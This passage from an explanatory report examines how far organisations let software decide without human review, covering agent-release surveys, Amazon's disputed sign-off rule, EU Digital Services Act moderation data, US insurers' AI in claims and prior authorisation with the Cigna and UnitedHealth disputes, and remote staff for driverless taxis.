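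These were not random samples, though. Different groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members chose to answer each month, so a change in the results may reflect who answered rather than what companies do. Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August, but they were more willing than average to drop human review, so this increase should have raised the August figure. Within this group, the share willing to drop human review fell from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the samples, such as industry or company size, could still explain part of the fall.

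An earlier survey helps rule out that July's results were a fluke. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports answers that 157 organisations gave in June. Its percentages are of all respondents, including any without agents, and the August results are available on the same basis.

| Release without human review | June, all 157 respondents | August, all 140 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
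| Building toward it within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
| Other answers, including no agents | About 12% | 18% |

The first two rows total 66% in June, after rounding, and 47% in August, another fall of 19 points. Among organisations with agents, the June share would be 75%, the same as in July, if nobody in the last row for June had agents, and 66% if they all did. Either way, August was lower than both earlier months.

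Most of the change was in companies' plans. The share that already allowed release without review fell by seven points, which chance could easily explain in samples of this size. The share building toward it fell by 13 points and the share ruling it out rose by 13, both larger changes than chance would usually produce. The surveys therefore give some reason to think that companies became more hesitant about future release without review, but little evidence that many brought back human review after removing it. VentureBeat's headline about the fall used the word "trust", which fits these results better than a claim about practice would.

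In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that an AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Renascence reports that in July, organisations with this experience were moving faster than others toward removing people from release decisions, so failures alone evidently don't make a company cautious. Why these organisations were moving faster is unknown. Perhaps they release more AI features, and so have both more failures and more pressure to automate.

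Companies that remove the last approval also need to notice when something goes wrong. In June, 23% of VentureBeat's respondents monitored whether their agents gave correct answers once in use, while 51% monitored only whether the agents were running. Monitoring only whether an agent is running would miss one that refunds postage twice, because every refund would go through quickly and without an error message.

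The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers in 177 countries. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and that 60% said agents could not make system changes without approval. The share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% over the previous year, so use can grow quickly without firms loosening control to a similar degree.

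These results look far more cautious than VentureBeat's, in large part because VentureBeat counted plans as well as current practice. In August, 32% of its respondents with agents already allowed some releases without human review, so about two-thirds did not. That is close to Stack Overflow's 60%, although a "system change" covers more than a release.

Stack Overflow's 63% is also compatible with the frequent use of automatic approval that Anthropic found. A developer who lets an agent run commands freely for an hour, then reads every line it wrote, could truthfully tell Stack Overflow that the agent never completes a task without human intervention.

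### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Amazon would respond by requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The newspaper attributed the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology.

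In its public response, Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Because the reported sign-off rule is unconfirmed, it should not count as an example of a company reducing its AI's autonomy.

The evidence for a broader tightening is stronger. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, first reported by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Treadwell also acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. An early version of a document for the same week's meeting listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, according to the *Financial Times*,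 but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a programme for roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says engineers had to document changes to these systems and get two reviews before releasing them.

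Both accounts could be accurate if the two reviews applied to every change on those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Amazon could then truthfully deny having a special rule for AI, even though engineers who used AI faced more checks than before. A rule based on the system is also easier to enforce than one based on authorship, because reviewers can look up whether a change affects payments but may not be able to tell whether a colleague used an agent to write it.

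In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool only gave advice, which puts it at level 4 at most on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The engineer made the decision and acted on it, so requiring approval of the agent's commands would not have helped. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and limits on the agent's autonomy would not have fixed that fault.

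## Content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act

Content moderation is how a platform enforces the law and its own rules on what users publish. When an online platform in the European Union (EU) removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also send a copy to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. In each statement, the platform must say whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

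The database allows an unusually direct comparison of platforms because it counts single decisions and every platform fills in the same fields. Most surveys of companies count firms or use cases and rely on vague categories. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Transparency* that platforms' earlier transparency reports gave totals for periods of six months or more and little information about individual decisions.

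### What one record contains

Suppose a video on a social network promises free kettles in the name of an online shop and asks viewers for their card details. The network's software recognises the scam and removes the video the same day. With the main fields from the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the record might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content |
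| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Category | Scams and/or fraud |
| Type of content | Video |
| Where the restriction applies | All EU countries |
| Date posted | 4 March 2026 |
| Date the restriction starts | 4 March 2026 |
| Source | Platform's own initiative |
| Facts | Video imitates a retailer and asks for card details |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated |

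The record has no link to the video and no field for appeals, and platforms may leave out the video's language. A researcher can therefore count the removal but can't check whether the video was a scam or whether the network later restored it.

The database also leaves out posts that a platform reviewed but left up. If software flags 100 videos, removes 60 by itself and passes the other 40 to moderators, who remove 10, the database will list 70 removals. Of these, 86% will be fully automated, although people decided 40% of the 100 cases.

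### Eight platforms compared

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million records from the same platforms for the second half of 2025.

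| Platform | Fully automated, 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024 | Fully automated, July to December 2025 | Records, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 92% | 91% | 169.3 million |
| YouTube | 28% | – | 51.9 million |
| Snapchat | At most 26% | – | 2.5 million |
| LinkedIn | At most 21% | – | 0.2 million |
| Pinterest | At most 2% | None | 169.1 million |
| Facebook | None | None | 184.1 million |
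| Instagram | None | None | 53.2 million |
| X | None | Almost none | 0.2 million |

The upper limits follow from the shares those platforms put in other categories. Dashes mark platforms that appear in a chart in the 2026 study without percentages.

If the companies' reports are taken at face value, TikTok lets software decide nine in ten of its restrictions, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, never lets software decide alone. In 2023 Meta described nearly all its decisions as partly automated. LinkedIn's most common entry was automated detection followed by a human decision. Pinterest reported that people found the content and software played some part in the decision.

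The figure for the whole database is much less useful for understanding social media. In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 43% of decisions were fully automated, out of 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms in 180 days. A few marketplaces supply most of the records, according to *EU DSA*, a website that summarises them by month. Google Shopping alone can remove hundreds of millions of product listings in a month.

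### How much of the gap is real

High volume is an obvious reason to automate. But TikTok and Pinterest filed almost the same number of records in the second half of 2025, so volume can't explain why they differ in how much they automate. Facebook filed more than either.

The type of content probably explains some of the gap. In the 2023 records, 56% of what TikTok restricted was text and 34% was video, while more than half of Facebook's and Instagram's records concerned whole accounts. Deleting a comment usually does its author little harm, but suspending an account can cut a small business off from its customers, so a company might reasonably want a person involved in suspensions. Some material is also easier for software to judge. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) notes that platforms mostly find terrorist and copyrighted material by matching it against known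 files, whereas toxic or hateful posts may need both software and people.

Much of the rest seems to come from the label "partly automated". Platforms could use it when a moderator approves each removal that software proposes, when a moderator bans one image and software deletes every copy, or when software removes posts by itself and staff later check a sample. Only in the first case does a person approve every restriction.

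Meta's case looks like the last one. In its 2023 transparency reports, Meta said that technology removed most violating content automatically, accounting for 94% of removals on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may avoid the label "fully automated" because its staff review the software's accuracy. They argue that the removals are still fully automated, because nobody is involved when the software acts. They are right if the field is meant to show who made the decision.

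Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, and Papaevangelou and Votta list 1,362 of them for 2023. If Meta still had that many in late 2025, each would have had to handle about 950 restrictions a day without a day off, or one every 30 seconds of an eight-hour shift. Meta may have hired more people since, and one decision can cover many copies of a post. Even so, these staff numbers also make it hard to believe that a person considered each of the 237 million restrictions.

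How companies label their decisions has a large effect on the overall share reported as fully automated. TikTok's fully automated decisions made up about 24% of all records the eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. If Meta had marked nine-tenths of its records as fully automated, the two companies' fully automated records would have made up 58% of the total, without any change in how either moderates.

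The platforms also contradict their own transparency reports, which the DSA requires. These reports have had a standard format since July 2025, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* explains that their categories now match the database's so that anyone can check one against the other. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

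| Platform | In the database | In the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |

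Software alone decided about 60% of TikTok's restrictions if people decided all of the roughly 90 million missing ones, and about 94% if software decided them all. The true share is probably near the top of that range, because TikTok's report and its database entries show similar levels of automation. LinkedIn and YouTube report far more automation than they enter in the database. Pinterest has the widest gap. In the database, it lists 99% of what it restricted as detected by people and the decisions as partly automated, but in its report it attributes most restrictions to automated means alone.

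The studies can't establish whether such conflicts come from mistakes, different ways of counting or different readings of the law. The conflicts were still on the agenda when the European Commission met the largest platforms in December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

### X's two accounts of itself

X, formerly Twitter, is the opposite of TikTok in the database. In the first 100 days it filed 466,000 records and marked every one as involving no automation in either detection or decision. But in its transparency report for an overlapping period, 28 August to 20 October 2023, X reported acting on 56,000 pieces of content, 36.5% of them by automated means, and on 2 million accounts, 74.3% of them by automated means. Across content and accounts combined, about 73% were handled by automated means.

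Other fields in X's records are also hard to believe. X recorded that it restricted every item on the day it was posted, and that 99.8% of the items were "synthetic media", a category for content such as AI-generated images. Manual work is usually slower. Papaevangelou and Votta found a median delay of over 30 days when TikTok restricted content only in France, where people did more of the detection. X plausibly fills in several fields with fixed values, in which case "not automated" is no more informative than "synthetic media".

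By the second half of 2025, X's database entries had hardly improved. Trujillo and colleagues found about 220,000 records, nearly all marked as manual and same-day, while X's transparency report listed 20.9 million restrictions just for breaches of its terms. X sends the database only decisions about illegal content, although the law also covers breaches of a platform's terms, so the entries cover roughly 1% of X's restrictions. X also filed nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median filing delay was 31 days.

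X openly describes its use of automation elsewhere. X's *TERREG Report 2025*, which covers terrorist content, states that technology flags the vast majority of the accounts it suspends for links to violent groups, and that automated methods stop users from sharing banned material again. The 2026 study rates X's transparency report much more highly than its database entries, and suggests that separate teams may prepare the two. Judged by the database alone, X would appear to trust software less than any other platform, but X says software did most of its moderation work in 2023.

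### Appeals, reversals and accuracy

Users can challenge a restriction through the platform's own complaints system, then before an independent out-of-court body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones, so they don't show whether software makes more mistakes than moderators do.

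The 30% reversal rate covers only restrictions that users appealed, so the share of all restrictions that are wrong could be much lower. If platforms had filed records for two years at the pace of mid-2026, they would have filed about 15 billion, and users would have appealed about 1% of those restrictions. This is a rough estimate, because the pace has varied and so many records concern shopping listings. At that rate, a million restrictions would lead to 10,000 appeals and 3,000 reversals. The error rate would be 0.3% if every user with a good case appealed and the platform judged each appeal correctly, or 30% if the appealed decisions were typical of all decisions. The true rate is presumably in between, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, but many won't bother over one deleted comment.

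Reversal rates can even make a better system look worse. Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. On the first, appealing is tedious, so only 500 users whose posts were removed by mistake appeal, along with 500 whose posts were removed correctly. On the second, appealing takes one tap, and those numbers are 900 and 8,100. If both platforms judge every appeal correctly, the first reverses 50% of the removals appealed and the second 10%, although the second corrects 900 mistakes and the first only 500.

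The law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the law. If users find it hard to appeal, a small number of appeals is poor evidence that they accept Meta's decisions.

A better test would be to recheck a random sample of automated decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025. The same number appears in TikTok's transparency report as its "precision", the share of flagged content that broke the rules. However, TikTok checks its own work, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the database doesn't contain the posts.

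Even highly precise automated moderation makes many mistakes at TikTok's scale. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million posts.

Precision also doesn't measure how much rule-breaking content the software misses. Recall measures the share it catches. For late 2025, TikTok reported recall of 94% and Facebook 52%, although Facebook's precision was 96% and its accuracy rounded to 100%. Accuracy is the least informative of the three when most posts are harmless. For example, if one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, software that never removes anything is 99.99% accurate.

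Comparing companies is risky here too. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. The first figure would mean that its software missed almost everything it should have caught, so YouTube may well have calculated it differently.

### Staff and software at TikTok and Meta

TikTok has cut its moderation staff for the EU by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in its August 2026 report, according to Social Media Today. The cuts seem to have stopped for now, since the latest count is 64 higher than the one for the second half of 2025.

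TikTok's mix of moderators had started to change earlier. Euronews (2024) reported that the number of German-speaking moderators had fallen from 837 to 597 in a year, while the number reviewing profiles or photos without needing a particular language had risen from 413 to 1,508. TikTok moderated content automatically by default, and its moderators' work included giving feedback to improve the software and adding context it lacked.

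A change in what TikTok counts could explain much of the increase in both the automated share of removals and total removals in its transparency reports, so these increases may not mean that software replaced the missing staff. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals of content other than advertisements were automated in September 2023, less than half the share for early 2026. But the database showed 95% for similar removals in late 2023. Total removals rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), to 104 million a year later. The standard reporting format was introduced between the earlier and later reports.

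In the database, the fully automated share hardly changed, from 92% in late 2023 to 91% in late 2025. The other decisions, in which people may have taken part, fell by 44%, from about 148,000 a day to about 83,000. That is close to the fall in staff, but the match may be a coincidence, because TikTok's database entries for 2025 leave out so many restrictions. If the missing restrictions included the same share of these decisions, the fall would be only about 14%. Moderators also spend time on posts they leave up, which the database never records.

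Researchers can't tell from the database whether Meta has shifted moderation decisions from people to software. Facebook and Instagram together filed about 870,000 records a day in late 2023 and 1.29 million a day in late 2025, an increase of almost half. Unless Meta's staff grew as fast or each person worked faster, software must have taken on more of the decisions. But Meta marked none of its records as fully automated in either period, and it could halve its moderation staff and still mark none that way.

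## Insurers and decisions about medical coverage

US insurance regulators have asked companies whether software or a person makes the decision, much the same question that platforms answer for the EU's database. State governments do most of the regulating and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Between 2021 and 2025, groups of states used their legal powers to survey large motor, home, life and health insurers, and promised to keep each company's answers confidential. In the life survey, they also agreed not to use the answers to judge whether companies were obeying the law, so those insurers had less reason to sound careful than the UK firms that answered their own supervisor.

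### Four kinds of insurance

*Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) brings the four surveys together. The table uses the paper's figures, with some corrections to those for life and health insurance. It counts insurers that use AI for a task, plan to use it or are exploring it.

| | Motor, 2021 | Home, 2023 | Life, 2023 | Health, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
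| Insurers that answered | 193 | 194 | 161 | 93 |
| Any task | 88% | 70% | 58% | 92% |
| Marketing | 53% | 53% | At most 47% | 57% |
| Pricing | 40% | 46% | At most 29% | 63% |
| Underwriting (deciding whom to insure) | 31% | 62% | At most 45% | – |
| Claims | 80% | 60% | – | 54% |
| Fraud detection | 58% | 55% | – | 65% |

For health insurers, Cole and colleagues give 84% for any task, but NAIC's full report shows that this is the share already using AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives the comparable figure as 92%. For life insurers, Cole and colleagues report that 128 companies use or plan to use AI in marketing, which can't be right because only 94 reported any use or interest. They added up the columns of a table in NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* that seems to count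 many companies twice. Subtracting the 19 insurers that marked marketing as not applicable from the 94 leaves at most 75, or 47% of those that answered.

Comparing the columns is also risky because the motor survey is four years older than the health survey. In addition, the motor and home surveys left out generalised linear models, a long-established type of statistical formula, while the life and health surveys included them.

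Regulators asked life insurers to classify each of their models by how much it decides. "Automation" means no human intervention on execution, "augmentation" means the model suggests an answer to a person who decides, and "support" means it provides information without suggesting an answer.

| What life insurers' models do | Automation | Augmentation | Support | Other | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
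| Assign applicants to a risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| Approve or deny applications | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 54% |
| Target online advertising | 38 | 25 | 16 | 14 | 41% |
| Choose who gets advertising by mail or phone | 12 | 63 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Set pricing assumptions | 5 | 24 | 17 | 1 | 11% |
| Choose offers for existing customers | 3 | 37 | 10 | 0 | 6% |

The pace of the work explains these differences better than the stakes do. The stakes can't be the main reason, because these insurers automate the decision to insure someone far more often than the decision to send someone a leaflet. An insurer sets a pricing assumption once for thousands of policies, and it can draw up a whole mailing list before posting anything, so one employee can check either in an afternoon. But applications arrive one at a time from customers waiting for an answer, and online advertisements have to appear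 as soon as a page loads.

The word "automation" is ambiguous here, as it was in the surveys of other industries. Insurers put 11 models in the automation category even though those models only feed into what the survey calls "non-automated" approvals and denials. The insurers may have meant that the model calculates a score by itself and an underwriter then decides. Some of the 29 models that approve or deny applications could work the same way.

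Home insurers drew similar lines between tasks. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that about half of their underwriting models were automated. In claims, over 60% of the models that sort incoming cases, or help recover money from whoever caused the damage, made recommendations to a person, as did most models that refer claims for fraud investigation. Only two home insurers used AI to determine how much to pay on a claim, compared with 50 motor insurers in the earlier survey. One possible reason is that car parts have list prices, while someone usually has to inspect damage to a home to estimate the cost of repairs.

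### Paying a small claim

Lemonade, a US insurer that sells renters', pet, car, home and life policies, goes much further. Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary* states that the company automates over 50% of its claims and pays over 50% instantly. Its spring 2026 shareholder letter referred to automation of "most support and claims interactions", according to PYMNTS's *Lemonade and Porch Show AI Is Rewriting Insurance Math*. That wording is weaker evidence of autonomy than the figure for instant payments, because an interaction could be as small as a customer asking where to upload a receipt.

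The claims that Lemonade's software settles may account for only a small part of the money the company pays out in claims, as small refunds did at the hypothetical Retailer A. No one can work out the real share unless Lemonade publishes the amounts.

Lemonade does publish the cost of handling claims as a share of premiums. Lemonade (2026) called its ratio of 5% in the second quarter of 2026 a record low, although it had already reported a ratio of about 4% in its spring letter. Higher premiums can lower the ratio, as can automation. If handling costs 15 dollars per customer, the ratio is 5% at a premium of 300 dollars and 4% at 375 dollars. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Lemonade's total premiums grew by 34% and its customers by 23%, so the average customer was paying about 9% more.

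Insurers can save money by paying small claims without review. If a review costs 40 dollars and reviewers would refuse 3% of claims, catching one bad claim costs about 1,330 dollars in staff time, so paying automatically saves money whenever the average claim is smaller than that. The share of bad claims may rise, though, because dishonest customers can learn which claims nobody reads.

In a 2021 blog post, the insurer Lemonade wrote that it had never let AI decline claims automatically and never would. Lemonade loses money if its software wrongly pays a claim, whereas the customer would lose if the software wrongly refused one.

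### Approving treatment and refusing it

Many US health plans require doctors to get the insurer's consent, called prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments. Humphreys reports how many insurers use, plan to use or are exploring AI to review requests for this consent.

| Type of plan | Insurers that sell it | AI to review for approval | AI to review for denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
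| Small employer | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

Among insurers that sell individual plans, 29 already used AI for approvals and 4 used it for denials, according to NAIC. These counts are not very reliable, because another table in the same report lists only 18 insurers with any prior authorisation AI in use. But the gap between approvals and denials is large for every type of plan, and the insurers' written comments support it. One insurer described a model that either approves a request automatically or sends it to a person for normal review. Several said the outside companies they hire to review requests may automate only approvals.

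One of those companies, Cohere, compares each request with past requests that clinicians reviewed and estimates the probability that the treatment is medically necessary. Its software approves the request if the probability is above a set threshold.

An insurer also has reason to automate approvals of small claims, because each mistake loses it little money. If the software approves a 500-dollar scan that a reviewer would have refused, the insurer loses 500 dollars and the patient has had an unnecessary scan. But the same financial reasoning gives the insurer no reason to protect patients from wrong denials, since a wrong denial saves it the price of the treatment unless someone appeals.

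Few patients appeal when an insurer denies coverage. Carroll (2025), in *Model act on insurer's use of AI*, a presentation for the American Medical Association, cites research by the health policy organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own Medicare coverage. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorisation denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. Of every 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a reversal, while nobody challenged the other 883. Even if those 883 were wrong only a quarter as often as the appealed ones, about 180 patients, nearly twice the number who won on appeal, would have gone without treatment that the plan should have covered, or paid for it themselves.

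The true number could be lower, because a plan may reverse a denial that was reasonable until the doctor sent in a missing document. Denials can still seriously harm patients. In another KFF survey that Carroll cites, 24% of patients who had experienced a denial could not get the recommended care, and 24% reported that their health had declined. The association represents doctors, who also lose income when insurers refuse to pay, but the appeal figures come from KFF.

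Insurers must therefore have other reasons for keeping people in charge of denials, such as older rules on medical review, the risk of lawsuits, and anger from doctors and patients. One insurer told the regulators that its staff "retain ultimate decision-making authority" over any denial, reduction or modification of services.

Software that can only approve requests still influences who gets a denial, even though the insurer can truthfully say that its AI never denies care. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 700, and doctors review the other 300 and deny 60 of them. The software made 70% of the decisions, although doctors made every denial. If the insurer raises the threshold so that the software approves only 500, and doctors keep denying a fifth of the requests they review, denials rise from 60 to 100. Doctors might keep denying the same share because they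 take a referral as a sign that something is wrong.

An insurer can also pay less without denying a claim by "downcoding" it, which means changing the billing code to one for a cheaper service. For individual plans, 18 insurers reported that they use AI for downcoding, plan to, or are exploring it. If a claim is downcoded by mistake, the doctor or hospital is the first to lose money, and a count of denials would not include the mistake.

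### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, made the practice of automating only approvals law. According to Cole and colleagues, the act allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may still approve a request by itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025.

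Other states have passed similar laws since then, with important differences in wording. All the start dates in the table had passed by December 2026.

| State and law | Start date | Main rule on denials |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | A qualified clinician must make any medical-necessity denial |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly" |
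| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review each medical-necessity denial |

Nebraska's rule looks the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature means AI was not the only basis for a denial. Arizona's is harder to satisfy, since a doctor who signs a batch of denials has not reviewed them individually. The Texas rule might prohibit software that recommends a denial to a doctor, depending on how courts read "partly".

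These laws don't cover every denial. California's rule applies to decisions about medical necessity, so software can still reject a claim because the plan excludes the service or the form has the wrong code. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, or to coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage separately require clinicians to review medical-necessity denials.

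Many more states have adopted a less strict measure, the NAIC's model bulletin on AI. Cole and colleagues put the number at 24 as of August 2025. The bulletin tells insurers to set up a programme for managing the risks of their AI systems but does not prescribe specific practices.

The new state laws can't fully explain why so few insurers use AI for denials. Humphreys released the survey results in May 2025, when only California's law was in force, and California was not one of the 16 states that took part. Some of the insurers probably also operate there, though, and may have preferred a single national policy.

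### Cigna's bulk denials

A law that requires a doctor to make coverage decisions is of little use if the doctor doesn't read the case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used software called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the test or procedure billed. When the two didn't match Cigna's list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

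At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 78 doctors full time for the two months. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the doctors had formal authority over the denials but almost no real authority.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it helps the company pay doctors faster. It also said that these reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. That is fair, but the patient may be billed for a test they have already had. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters for laws that apply only to AI, but doesn't affect whether a doctor considered the claim.

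Cigna's best defence of the 1.2 seconds would be that a doctor had already approved the list. If a vitamin test is never justified for a certain diagnosis, a doctor learns nothing more by opening each file. But a patient's records may contain a reason for the test that the billing code leaves out.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. The ruling did not establish that Cigna acted illegally, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened. It also did not confirm the review times, which journalists reported from company records.

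### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is about how free its staff were to disagree with the software. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program, nH Predict, to estimate from earlier patients' records how long a Medicare Advantage patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued, alleging that the company relied on these estimates instead of doctors' judgment and stopped paying for care too early.

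That month, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict estimated. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is right, employees could spend an hour on every file and still have almost no authority, so a regulator who measured only review time would miss the problem.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide for informing families and care providers about the help a patient may need. The company says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

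The lawsuit also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But it puts the share of patients who appeal at only about 0.2%. The high reversal rate is troubling but, as with appeals against content moderation, it is poor evidence about the decisions that nobody challenged.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim could continue because UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A court could therefore examine whether the company had kept that promise, though the judge did not decide that question in this ruling.

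### How regulators could check

Regulators have started to ask insurers for better evidence of human review. In August 2026, NAIC's working group on AI heard from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), when Imsirovic asked insurers how they govern AI, their most consistent answer was that a human is in the loop. Imsirovic heard this mostly in conversation and had not seen much documentation. AI agents were mostly in early pilots, usually in low-stakes roles such as answering common questions.

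Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the software's result, changed it or stopped the process. That standard is easy to meet, since an insurer that issues 300,000 denials could surely find one such case. More useful evidence would be how often doctors approve requests that the software had marked for denial, and how long they spend on each case. An examiner could also secretly add requests that any competent doctor would approve and count how many the reviewers deny, much as Anthropic tested programmers with dangerous commands.

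Twelve states spent much of 2026 testing a standard set of questions for examining insurers' use of AI. Some states used the questions during examinations they had already planned. The working group aimed to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting.

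## Driverless taxis and remote staff

Nobody can approve a driverless taxi's decisions one at a time, because the car may have less than a second to brake, whereas a doctor can take a day to review a request for treatment. Companies instead either put a person in the car who can take over or have staff elsewhere help when the software gets stuck. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks.

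The table compares three taxi companies: Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet), the carmaker Tesla, and Zoox (owned by Amazon). The details about remote staff come from the companies' letters of February and March 2026.

| | Person in the car, late 2026 | What remote staff may do | Remote staff and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Nobody | Answer questions and suggest a path | About 70 on duty for 3,000 cars |
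| Tesla in Austin | Apparently nobody | Advise, change the route, nudge the car, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not published |
| Tesla in the San Francisco Bay Area | Safety driver | Not published for this service | Not published |
| Zoox | Nobody | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Not published |

Tesla told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025. But Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only in August 2026 that the cars seemed to be running without supervision. According to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated news article, every Tesla taxi in the Bay Area still has a safety driver, and California licenses the service as an ordinary charter business.

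Tesla's newest taxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel (Curry 2026, *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*). It joined the Austin fleet in September (Jewiss 2026, *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*). A company can easily put a safety driver back into an ordinary car if it performs badly, but a safety driver would have no way to steer a Cybercab.

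### When a car gets stuck

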